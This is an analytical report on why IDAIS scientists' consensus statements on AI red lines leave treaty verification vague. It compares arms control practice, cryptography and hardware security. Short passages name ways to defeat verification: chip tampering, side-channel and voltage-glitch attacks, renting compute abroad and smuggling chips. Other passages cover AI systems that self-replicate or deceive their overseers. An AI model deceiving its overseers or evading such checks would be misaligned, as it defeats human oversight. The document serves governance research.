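# Verification and arms control expertise in cross-border AI scientist dialogues

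## The dialogues, the professions and what verification means

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where AI researchers from China and Western countries discuss the gravest risks of AI and sign a short consensus statement. The participants have proposed red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that AI systems should never have or show, and have asked governments to agree on measures to keep AI systems from crossing them. They have written much less about how one government would check that another was keeping such an agreement. Most signatories are machine learning scientists, and few design secure hardware, work as cryptographers or have negotiated an arms control treaty. It is an open question whether the choice of participants explains why they have written so little about checking. Different professions also mean different things by "checking".

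### Track II diplomacy

Track I dialogues are official talks between governments. The United States and China began track I talks on AI in September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #82* (2026). A track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts and former officials from rival states, none of whom can commit a government. Guest, Aird and Heide explain in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) that participants may keep close ties to their governments as long as everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity. The classic precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expect a similar imbalance between Chinese and American participants in AI dialogues. IDAIS is one of several track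 II dialogues. Another, which the Brookings Institution runs with Tsinghua University, relies on security experts and former officials more than IDAIS does.

Such meetings matter only if officials take something from them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, credits track II statements on AI, including the first two from IDAIS, with having informed later official negotiations. This is a general claim of influence and does not link any clause in an official text to a sentence the scientists wrote.

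### The five meetings

Four people convened the first dialogue in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, so the event is called IDAIS-Oxford. It took place shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the meeting with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation. FAR.AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), said the meeting was meant to build a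 shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop that first meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised the series since. The Forum began as a project under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella and is now an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

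The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and produced the list of red lines for which the series is best known. The third, held in Venice in September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, as partner, addressed how to enforce those red lines. Its session topics included verification. In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners, to discuss AI systems that deceive the people who build and oversee them.

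The fifth meeting, which the organisers had planned for early 2026, took place from 17 to 19 April at the Royal Society in London, according to a Chinese-language notice from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, co-hosted it. The subject had moved from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse them. Participants called on states to prevent the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

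The format has stayed fairly constant. A few dozen people at most meet for two to four days, agree on a text and sign it, and at several of the meetings they have then presented it to officials or executives. In Beijing, the scientists held the discussion that led to the statement on the first day and met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. In Venice, they worked on the text first and then showed it to a group of policy experts that included former heads of state. Some drafting may well happen before anyone travels, but the time is still short. American and Russian negotiators took about a year to negotiate the 2010 nuclear treaty New START, although they already knew much of its subject matter from earlier treaties.

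Some of this clearly resembles the advice in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers that Heide wrote with Oliver Guest and Michael Aird in the same month as the Ditchley meeting. They had in mind a dialogue about AI systems whose goals go wrong, with Chinese and American participants, no official representatives, and mainly people with a technical background in AI. They advised organisers to encourage joint truth-seeking and avoid anything that felt like a negotiation. They also warned against dwelling on military uses, since national security tends to bring out zero-sum thinking, but they still listed tracking large clusters of AI chips among the ideas worth discussing. One of the three now runs the series, but the guide does not record how the Safe AI Forum chose each guest.

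### What the four professions do

Suppose all four professions face the same problem. Two states have agreed to tell each other before training any AI model with more than a set amount of computation.

Machine learning scientists spend their working days planning training runs, preparing data, checking whether models are learning, and testing the results on standard sets of problems. Those who work on safety also try to provoke models into bad behaviour, or look inside the network for its cause. They would ask whether the agreement should limit computation, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less of it, and a modest amount of further training can give an existing model new skills. They know which capabilities are worth worrying about and how far to trust a test for them. In most of their experiments, though, they hold the model themselves and run it on machines they have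 no reason to distrust. Even when they test whether a model is deceptive, their experiments aren't usually designed to detect a government handing over the wrong model.

Hardware security engineers design chips that will not run altered software, store secret keys where software cannot reach them, and build enclosures that show signs of tampering. Their work also includes attacking such devices. Two standard techniques are to record a chip's power consumption while it encrypts data and work out the key from the fluctuations, and to disturb the voltage at the right instant so that the chip skips a security check. For the agreement on training runs, someone might propose a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits its use. The engineer would ask whether the chip's owner, with six months, a laboratory, a good budget and a strong motive, could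 make it send false reports. The same worry applies to a network tap, a device on a data centre's cables that records traffic so that inspectors can check declared computations.

A cryptographer mostly writes definitions and proofs. The first step is an adversary model, a stated assumption about what a cheating party can see, alter and compute. The cryptographer then designs a protocol and argues that any adversary who broke it would also have to solve a mathematical problem widely believed to be intractable. Much of the field concerns parties who distrust each other but need a joint answer. In 1982 Yao, who later convened IDAIS, posed the problem of two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes, and he showed that they can. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Given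 the training agreement, a cryptographer would look for the exact statement that needs proof and the least information that would prove it. Mathematics cannot establish whether the numbers that go into the proof describe all the chips in the country.

Arms control practitioners include negotiators, inspectors and treaty scientists. Negotiators spend at least as much time persuading the ministries and armed services in their own capital as they do on definitions and counting rules. Inspectors visit bases and factories and report any differences between what they find and what the host declared. Treaty scientists build and test the instruments that inspectors carry. Practitioners would immediately worry about the word "training" in the agreement, because a party that wanted to evade the limit would call its run something else. They would ask which buildings inspectors may enter, at how many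 hours' notice, and what happens if the host refuses. They tend to know a good deal about what states concede and how earlier parties cheated, but few could say whether a given training run was dangerous.

### Two senses of one word

In engineering, system verification means checking whether a system meets its specification. Song, Xue and colleagues use "verification" this way in *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda for AI safety. They divide creating a trustworthy AI system into defining its purpose, building it, and verification, which they define as "Assessing if the system works as specified". Three of the four IDAIS conveners, Bengio, Russell and Zhang, sat on the document's planning committee.

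In arms control, verification means finding out whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Saad Siddiqui, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS, used the word in this sense in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026). He argued that because the United States and China trust each other so little, any future agreement between them on advanced AI would depend on trustworthy checks comparable to those of nuclear arms control or of the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew observation aircraft over one another's territory. He was giving a personal opinion, but he added that verification has been a key topic at IDAIS. Below, "verification" on its own means treaty verification.

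"Developers shall verify that their models cannot copy themselves to other computers without human approval" is a clear requirement for system verification, and a machine learning scientist could start on it tomorrow. The scientist could put the model on an isolated network, give it the tools and passwords it would need, instruct or tempt it to copy itself, repeat the trial a few hundred times and count the successes. People could still argue about how hard the testers tried, and a clean result would not prove that the model is incapable of copying itself. As a promise from one state to another, however, the same sentence provides no basis for treaty verification, because it specifies nothing for an inspector to examine. The second state would receive a certificate that a model had passed, but could not tell whether the tested model was the one in use, whether the developer had trained it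 further the following week, or whether there was another model in an undisclosed data centre.

Conversely, "Inspectors may count the AI chips in every declared data centre" is a usable treaty provision, but counting chips doesn't show how any model behaves.

Both senses of verification can appear in a single clause. FAR.AI's summary of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), reports a call for techniques that would let states verify safety claims made by developers, "and potentially other states". A national regulator could verify developers' claims by using legal power to demand the model and the records. Most of the difficulty comes from verifying other states' claims, because no regulator can compel a foreign government.

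### Six questions

A verification provision is complete when it covers six questions. No treaty lists them, and the answers are spread across articles, protocols and annexes. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, covered nearly all of them in an easy-to-follow form.

1. What does the agreement limit? New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Warheads and missiles are objects that people can count, given rules about what counts as one.

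2. What does each party declare? Every six months each side gave the other figures for its forces, with locations and an identifying number for each missile and bomber. A declaration gives inspectors something to compare with what they find, so that a single undeclared missile is evidence of a breach.

3. What do inspectors measure? They need an observable, something that comes out differently when a party complies and when it cheats. At a missile base the observable was the number of warheads on one missile, which the inspectors chose after the host had declared the loading of every missile there.

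4. Who inspects, and with what access? Under New START the inspectors were officials of the rival state, who could make up to 18 visits a year, at short notice, to sites on an agreed list. Other treaties give the job to an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

5. How likely are the inspectors to catch a violation in time? "In time" depends on how quickly cheating pays. The IAEA works with explicit figures: for separated plutonium, its goal is to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month.

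6. How does the agreement protect secrets and settle disputes? The host could drape covers over the warheads, so that inspectors saw how many there were and learned little about their design. Complaints went to a standing commission of the two governments, which met in private.

The answers depend on one another. More access makes cheating easier to detect but also exposes more secrets, and even the most precise instrument is useless at an undeclared site. An agreement can also fail when the answers are good. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

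Many proposals for international cooperation on AI do not attempt verification. A hotline between capitals or a promise to report accidents is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting or verifying anything. Such measures may be well worth having, but they leave all six questions unanswered. A consensus statement that a few dozen people write in two or three days could hardly answer them in full, but it can name the quantity to limit or the body that would inspect in a single sentence.

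## The case that the guest list explains the vague language

The IDAIS texts do not specify what inspectors would count or who would send them. One explanation is that hardly any of the participants work on verification. On this view, people are specific about what they know, so a group made up mostly of machine learning scientists will describe dangerous AI systems with some care but leave open how one government would check another.

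### How a guest list could shape a text

A group that has to present its text to officials tends to write sentences its members can defend under questioning. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the text from Beijing, rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself without human approval. The rule covers new systems of similar ability as well as exact copies, which closes a loophole that a layperson would probably miss. The signatories also wrote from experience when they asked developers for "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", all of which are forms of system verification. They proposed "an international audit" of national regulations as a cross-border check, but did not specify who would carry it out or what the auditors could see.

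The scientists' fifth red line rules out AI systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the other four. This covers deception by the AI system itself, which is the kind safety researchers study. The text doesn't mention a government that shows inspectors one model and runs another. This is probably the best textual evidence for the composition view, since the group had deception in mind and still wrote down only the kind its members work on.

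Verification specialists also ask how someone could evade or defeat the checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief that drew on a roundtable with several verification researchers, gives examples. A developer could escape checks tied to a location by renting computing power in another country. Someone could smuggle chips, or alter them before they reach a secured building. The confidentiality features of current chips would probably not withstand attacks by every state. If a participant raises one of these points during drafting, the others have to answer it or weaken a claim that would otherwise go through unchanged.

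Political caution could produce the same gaps, so the most useful cases are those where being specific would have carried no political risk. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, called for research into "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods" but didn't specify whom the methods should be secure against. It could have asked for methods that stay secure when a state has the chips in its own laboratory. That phrase commits no government to anything, and a hardware security engineer would very likely want it in a research call. Political caution therefore doesn't easily explain the omission, although brevity might.

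The guest list cannot explain all of the vague language, because the scientists were also vague about their own subject. The Beijing text forbids AI systems to "unduly" increase their power, and nobody defined "unduly", even though power-seeking is a standard topic in AI safety research.

### Who argues something close to this

No published study appears to test whether the participants' professions caused the vagueness. Several authors make parts of the argument, but nobody seems to have published the full argument about IDAIS.

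Fujimoto and Benz (2026) come closest to making this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and wrote the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main academic meetings. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, but that neither its diplomacy nor its technical verification is ready for the most advanced AI models.

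Fujimoto and Benz illustrate the problem with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts developed a radiation detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, so trained inspectors could check a measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. In their view, no current method can establish whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and research into the inner workings of neural networks has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

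Fujimoto and Benz call for joint research and for venues where experts from many disciplines can talk openly, and they advise AI researchers to learn how arms control experts think about agreements, verification and deterrence. These recommendations fit the view that the guest list explains the vague language. But they also want AI researchers to take "a leading role", because somebody has to define and measure a dangerous capability before anyone can verify its absence. This partly reverses the guest-list view, in which the scientists lack what arms control practitioners already know. If Fujimoto and Benz are right, a negotiator who joined an IDAIS meeting might ask for an observable indicator for the red lines in question and learn that nobody has one.

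In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting divides the work in much the same way. Dong writes from a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, yet gives scientists the job of determining which capabilities need testing and how independent checks could work without exposing trade secrets.

Arms control scholars have also criticised AI diplomacy directly. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), all affiliated with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that it has moved faster than arms control diplomacy in some areas, but "at a higher level of generality". They are referring to the intergovernmental summits on AI safety and on military AI, where they think nuclear and biological arms control can get overlooked in broader discussions. They add that AI developers, governments and security experts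 each see only part of the problem, and that no standing forum brings them together. Their point about the missing forum is close to the composition view, but their point about broader discussions is a criticism of the agenda.

Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* locates the gap elsewhere, between an international body with deep expertise but no authority over AI companies and companies with no international obligations. Inviting the body's experts to a dialogue would not give it that authority. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya appeals for cryptographers, chip designers and network engineers to work on verification, and calls the field "bottlenecked by talent, funding, and coordination capacity". The appeal is about building devices, but it suggests that an organiser who wanted such people at a dialogue would have had few candidates.

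Some specialists would rather have no agreement at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, ask how a state would cheat, which is the question that is missing according to the composition view. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to sign and then evade any limits, while American law would hold American companies to them. They also argue that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. In more detail, they claim that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent. That claim is harder to credit to their expertise, because they disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section where it appears. The UN board's scientists,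 by contrast, describe computing power as detectable and measurable.

### What the view predicts

If the composition view is right, adding specialists to a dialogue should lead participants to answer more of the six questions in their text, even if the politics and purpose of the meeting stay the same. The ideal experiment would give two groups the same assignment and the same three days, include specialists in only one group, and have readers score the texts without knowing which group wrote them. Nobody has run this experiment, and the closest comparisons are all flawed.

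In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament, gathered about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students to apply the history of arms control to AI. They met for two days, about as long as the Beijing dialogue, and worked in teams on questions that the IDAIS texts leave open. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues considered who should inspect, and recommended starting with government oversight of AI laboratories under bilateral arrangements while states build the institutions for a multilateral one. Another write-up from the event (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026) reports that international inspection bodies have used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. It proposes continuous monitoring of computing power as the main check on AI, with on-site inspections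 as a backstop.

This is the kind of text that the composition view predicts. But the assignment could account for much of the difference, because the organisers gave the teams a database of arms control agreements to work from and no team needed 60 signatures.

The UN board's brief has a similar problem. Stuart Russell, one of the four IDAIS conveners, took part in the roundtable behind it, alongside several people who had written about verifying AI agreements. The brief lists quantities that inspectors could track, such as the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their location. Russell thus contributed to a much more specific text when he worked with a different group. But the brief was entirely about verification and had six pages to cover it.

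The conference that Shaw and colleagues describe counts against this explanation. More than 100 people from universities, governments, American national laboratories and the AI industry met in Pacific Grove, California, in April 2026 to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction. They included Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START. The conference secretariat afterwards released seven principles, the first of which is that "AI must protect human survival". Only one mentions verification, and it covers the responsible use of AI as a monitoring tool, not how anyone would check an agreement about AI. The organisers wanted a common starting point for laboratories and governments, and a meeting with that purpose seems to produce general language even when an experienced negotiator attends.

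Treaties are a harder test, since governments have had professional negotiators for all the modern ones. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight, which they call a political choice. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections are automatic. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored about 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that could be just as deadly, scored about 19. The team attributed such outliers to the political conditions of the negotiations. Both papers came out of the Uppsala event, and the scores depend on weights the team chose, but a 40-point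 gap would be hard to remove by adjusting them.

These findings show that expertise is not enough to produce verification provisions. They don't show what happens without it, so a proponent of the composition view can still argue that it is necessary.

### Why a briefing might not have been enough

If the language was vague because the participants knew too little about verification, the organisers could have sent them something to read. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), published six months before the first dialogue, reviewed how verification worked under three types of nuclear agreement and what that implied for AI. The Safe AI Forum's staff knew the subject too. Saad Siddiqui co-wrote *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which opens with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and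 Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

The Shanghai dialogue is the most awkward case for the composition view. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 July 2025, less than three weeks before the dialogue began, set out several possible agreements on AI and ways to verify them. Its assumptions about the technology and the politics were deliberately pessimistic, according to its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which comes close to an adversary model. Its 27 authors included Robert Trager, who directs the initiative, and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum. Both signed the Shanghai statement, as IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records. The statement called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body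 to coordinate standards and verification, but it did not include the report's detail. The simplest version of the composition view, that nobody present knew how to do better, therefore fails for Shanghai.

A more careful version of the argument is that prominent scientists may prefer to leave out a provision they could explain only by pointing to a colleague, because every signatory lends their reputation to the whole text. Yoshua Bengio can explain to a minister why no AI system should copy itself without permission, but he would find it much harder to explain why inspectors need 18 visits a year and not five. A staff member who wanted such a provision would have little standing to insist on it. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about private discussions.

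There is somewhat better evidence that reading is a poor substitute for experience. In a Carnegie Endowment text (2020), Gottemoeller recalled that her team decided early in the New START talks to drop the counting rules of earlier treaties, which credited each type of missile with a fixed number of warheads. The team believed it would learn more about actual deployments without those rules. A scientist who had studied the older treaties would reasonably have copied the rules.

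The people who train negotiators seem to agree that such judgement takes practice. For *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought together 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers for three days, which included a simulated negotiation about warheads. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Negotiating Stability* describes a fellowship run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which 20 younger specialists learn from veteran negotiators in person. If people who already work in the field need this much practice, a briefing paper would not teach a computer scientist to draft a treaty, though it might have been enough to produce one sentence that named an inspecting body.

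Specialists may also disagree too much to help with a consensus text. The UN board reported that expert estimates for hardware that could verify agreements between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Engineers at opposite ends of that range could explain to an IDAIS meeting exactly what they disagree about, but they could not both sign a sentence that relied on the hardware.

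## The case that purpose, politics and timing explain it

The IDAIS texts might have stayed vague even with verification specialists in the room, because any dialogue that ends in a signed text has to leave out what some participants would refuse to sign. Governments also may not want inspectors, in which case precise wording would have achieved nothing. And in 2023 and 2024 there may have been little to write down, because hardly anyone had worked out how to verify an agreement on AI.

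### A text that everyone has to sign

In Beijing and Venice, the scientists had roughly a day of discussion to agree on a text. On the first day in Beijing, they presented their research agendas, discussed possible regulation and arrived at the list of red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The senior Chinese officials who saw the list the next day were apparently enthusiastic. In Venice, the topics on the first day included early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, according to IDAIS. If the sessions were about equally long, the scientists discussed verification for an hour or two. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on the second day and also signed the statement.

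Many of the signatories also had employers to consider. In Shanghai they included a researcher at Anthropic, an adviser to xAI and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. Another was a director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that helps set Chinese standards, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Inspectors would presumably want to enter the data centres that these companies use. One or two people could have declined to sign a statement that mentioned such visits, whereas a general call for verification poses no problem for anyone.

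Who signs such a statement may matter more to its purpose than the details it contains. Guest and colleagues worry that American and Chinese developers will each hold back on safety measures because they expect the other side to do nothing. A public statement can help by showing each side that experts in both countries are concerned, and that the other side knows this too. Guest and colleagues also suggest that organisers discourage participants from sharing technical specifics, so that nobody learns how to build more powerful systems. A serious discussion of how to detect a hidden training run would soon reach such specifics. It is unclear whether IDAIS has such a rule.

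In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, said that track II meetings let participants explore ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. But he added that officials have no time to write 50-page studies and rely on outside experts for that depth. So officials apparently want detail from these experts, though a public statement may be the wrong place for it.

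Diplomats sometimes leave a phrase vague so that each side can read it in its own way. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait regarded Taiwan as part of China, without saying whether it agreed. The phrase "globally trusted verification methods" in the Venice statement could work similarly. An American reader may picture tamper-resistant chips, while a Chinese reader may picture an international body that Washington does not control.

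There is little evidence that the IDAIS drafters did this deliberately. Two published versions of the Venice statement differ in ways that look a bit like bargaining. In the version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, funds for safety and verification research should eventually reach a third of AI research and development. In the IDAIS text that a policy database archived, the target is "a significant fraction". It is unclear which version came first, but the sentences about verification between states are identical in both.

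In the English version of the London statement, the signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", while the official Chinese translation, published by Tsinghua AIR, has them commit to working together. That might be a diplomatic choice, but the translation also changes "trillions of dollars" to hundreds of billions, so carelessness is at least as likely.

The claim that fewer people sign a more detailed statement also has a counterexample. In Beijing, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance both signed the IDAIS statement, which asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. That demand was precise, and expensive for their employers. Perhaps they signed because nobody expected anyone to enforce it, but nobody would have expected anyone to enforce a sentence about inspectors either.

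### Governments that do not want inspectors

If neither Washington nor Beijing will accept inspectors, the wording of an unofficial statement makes no difference. The two governments have had trouble even agreeing on what to discuss. Ryan Hass, a former American official who spoke with Edelman for Brookings, called the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. According to Dong, Beijing suspects that tests based on American companies' closed models serve those companies' interests, while Washington takes little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider can check.

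A state that believes it is behind has a further reason to refuse, because secrecy lets it look stronger than it is. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. The Soviet Union had fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared, which accurate photographs could have revealed. In AI, a count of the chips in Chinese data centres might show Washington how large its lead was and how many chips had reached China despite American export controls. American officials could then tighten the controls or decide they did not need an agreement. The leading state worries that inspectors who can examine a training run may learn how to reproduce it.

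Part of this reluctance may come from the lack of a method that both sides trust. An official who thinks about AI inspections probably imagines foreign experts walking through the country's data centres. The same official might accept a device that confirmed one agreed fact and revealed nothing else. Dong similarly argues that scientists should build tools that reduce the need for political trust instead of waiting for it. The Venice signatories seem to have agreed, since they wrote that trusted verification methods had allowed states to commit to agreements in the past. This argument is reasonable but limited, because governments have also abandoned treaties that had good technical work behind them.

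Official reluctance doesn't by itself explain why the scientists left out a precise sentence, since scientists often ask for things that governments do not want. The participants must have had reasons of their own, and Guest and colleagues suggest some plausible ones. Officials may treat an unofficial dialogue as an attempt to interfere in foreign policy, contact with a rival country can damage a participant's career, and close ties to the government may limit what Chinese participants can say. The Carnegie Endowment describes similar constraints on the founders of China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. They needed a body that could join international discussions and still fit into domestic politics, where safety ranked below economic growth.

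If such caution shaped the IDAIS texts, they would be specific about what a government may check at home and vague about what it may check abroad, and this is roughly the case. At the first meeting, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the scientists asked governments to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits of developers' information security and models. In Beijing, they asked for the registration of training runs above a threshold of computing power. An inspector could measure data centres and computing power, but the scientists assigned this task to domestic regulators.

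This is a problem for the composition view, because the signatories evidently knew of something to count. Defenders of that view can answer that a regulator can order a company to disclose its data centres, but a foreign inspector has to find any that the host government is hiding, so adapting the idea would take a specialist.

### Little to cite in 2023 and 2024

When the scientists met at Ditchley in October 2023, Baker's review of the lessons from nuclear verification was available, but only a few researchers had published proposals for verifying an agreement on AI. More detailed technical reports followed in 2025 and 2026. At their later meeting in Venice, before those reports appeared, the scientists wrote cautiously that new methods "may" in future let states check one another's claims, including declarations of significant training runs, and that audits, software records and mechanisms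 on AI chips could "eventually" play a part. They wanted international teams to develop and stress-test these methods, which is close to what a hardware security engineer would have asked for.

This was an accurate description of the field in 2024. Scientists are trained not to claim more than they can show, and endorsing a method prematurely could have done harm. If they had recommended a particular chip mechanism and an engineer had broken it the following year, opponents of an agreement would have had an easy argument against one. Even in August 2026, Dong described verifiable safety as "still at an early stage".

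The immaturity of verification methods matters more for some provisions than for others. Researchers would need new cryptography or new hardware to prove that a training run used only permitted data, without revealing the data. An inspector counting the chips in a declared building mostly needs access and a list, as missile inspectors did. Nobody could have said in 2024 how likely such a count was to expose a government hiding a second building. That uncertainty explains why the scientists made no promises about detecting violations, but it doesn't really explain why they named nothing for foreign inspectors to count.

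### What the same people write elsewhere

All of these causes may have acted together. Participants in an Athens workshop on red lines considered political feasibility, measurement problems and clear definitions when assessing what enforcement would require, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

Still, each explanation leads to a different expectation:

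- If the need for signatures is the main cause, the same scientists should write in detail whenever nobody has to sign, and their consensus statements should still be vague in ten years' time.
- If politics is the main cause, the statements should follow the governments. Once American and Chinese officials take up a topic in talks of their own, a dialogue with an unchanged guest list should become more specific about it.
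- If the methods were simply immature, statements from 2026 onwards should be more specific than those from 2024, however many people have to sign.

If any of these explanations is right, the same people will be specific when they write for another purpose or at a later date, and organisers don't need to change who they invite.

Some evidence supports the explanation based on purpose. Robert Trager, who signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, also helped write the 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, and Stuart Russell contributed to the UN board's brief. But both worked with people who study verification, so the composition view would predict the same result. A clean test would require a long report on verification by the IDAIS scientists alone, and they do not appear to have written one.

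The later statements offer less support. According to Concordia AI, much of the Shanghai statement echoed earlier IDAIS texts. The red lines that the scientists wanted to make verifiable there were "behavioral" ones, which concern what AI systems do and don't specify what states must do. The London statement of April 2026 is a better test, because by then the scientists had detailed reports to draw on, and the Oxford initiative that had published one of them co-hosted the meeting. They signed a long text with about a dozen recommendations, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces in full. It covers details such as memory-safe programming languages, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and filtering dangerous biology out of training data. A group of this kind can therefore agree on plenty of detail in three days, but the text contains nothing about how one state would verify another's conduct.

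The change of subject explains much of the London text's detail. Washington and Beijing both fear that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI, as Edelman noted, and neither has to inspect the other to protect its own hospitals and power stations. If politics is the main cause of vagueness, we would expect the scientists to be specific on this subject. The London text is harder to reconcile with the idea that detail reduces the number of signatures, and it does not support the argument from timing.

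At least one recommendation from London did raise the problem of verification. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds, backed by a legal compact, above which a developer would have to test a model and delay its release. If American companies delay their releases, the US government will want to know whether Chinese companies are doing the same. Outsiders can see when a developer publishes a model, but they cannot easily tell whether the developer tested it first or is already using it internally.

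Defenders of the composition view can accept that a consensus statement has to be short and inoffensive, and still ask why this one names nothing that states could observe to check on each other. One sentence would have been enough, such as "Researchers should establish whether chip counts and electricity use would reveal another state's undeclared training runs." That sentence commits no government to inspections and makes no claim about existing technology, so political caution and the immaturity of the field don't explain its absence very well. The scientists had at least four topics to cover in a day in Venice and may not have thought of it, and someone who works on inspections would have been more likely to.

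## Who signed the statements, and what they say about verification

For the first four dialogues, IDAIS lists 19 signatories at Ditchley, 24 in Beijing, 31 in Venice and 32 in Shanghai. Many signed more than one statement, so the 106 signatures belong to 58 people. Six signed all four: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum.

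### Sorting the names

The table below lists each person under their main occupation at the time of signing. Scientists who run a company or an institute count as scientists, even if they once held public office. Staff of government agencies, state-affiliated institutes, standards bodies and international organisations count as officials, as do former officials who did not make their careers in science. IDAIS gives no affiliation for four people (Fu Ying, Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme and Maria Eitel), so they are classified by their public careers. The last three rows count some people again, each using a different definition of a verification specialist.

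| | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 | 58 |
| AI researchers and other scientists | 14 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 32 |
| Policy and governance researchers | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Current and former officials | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Organisers, funders and business people | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
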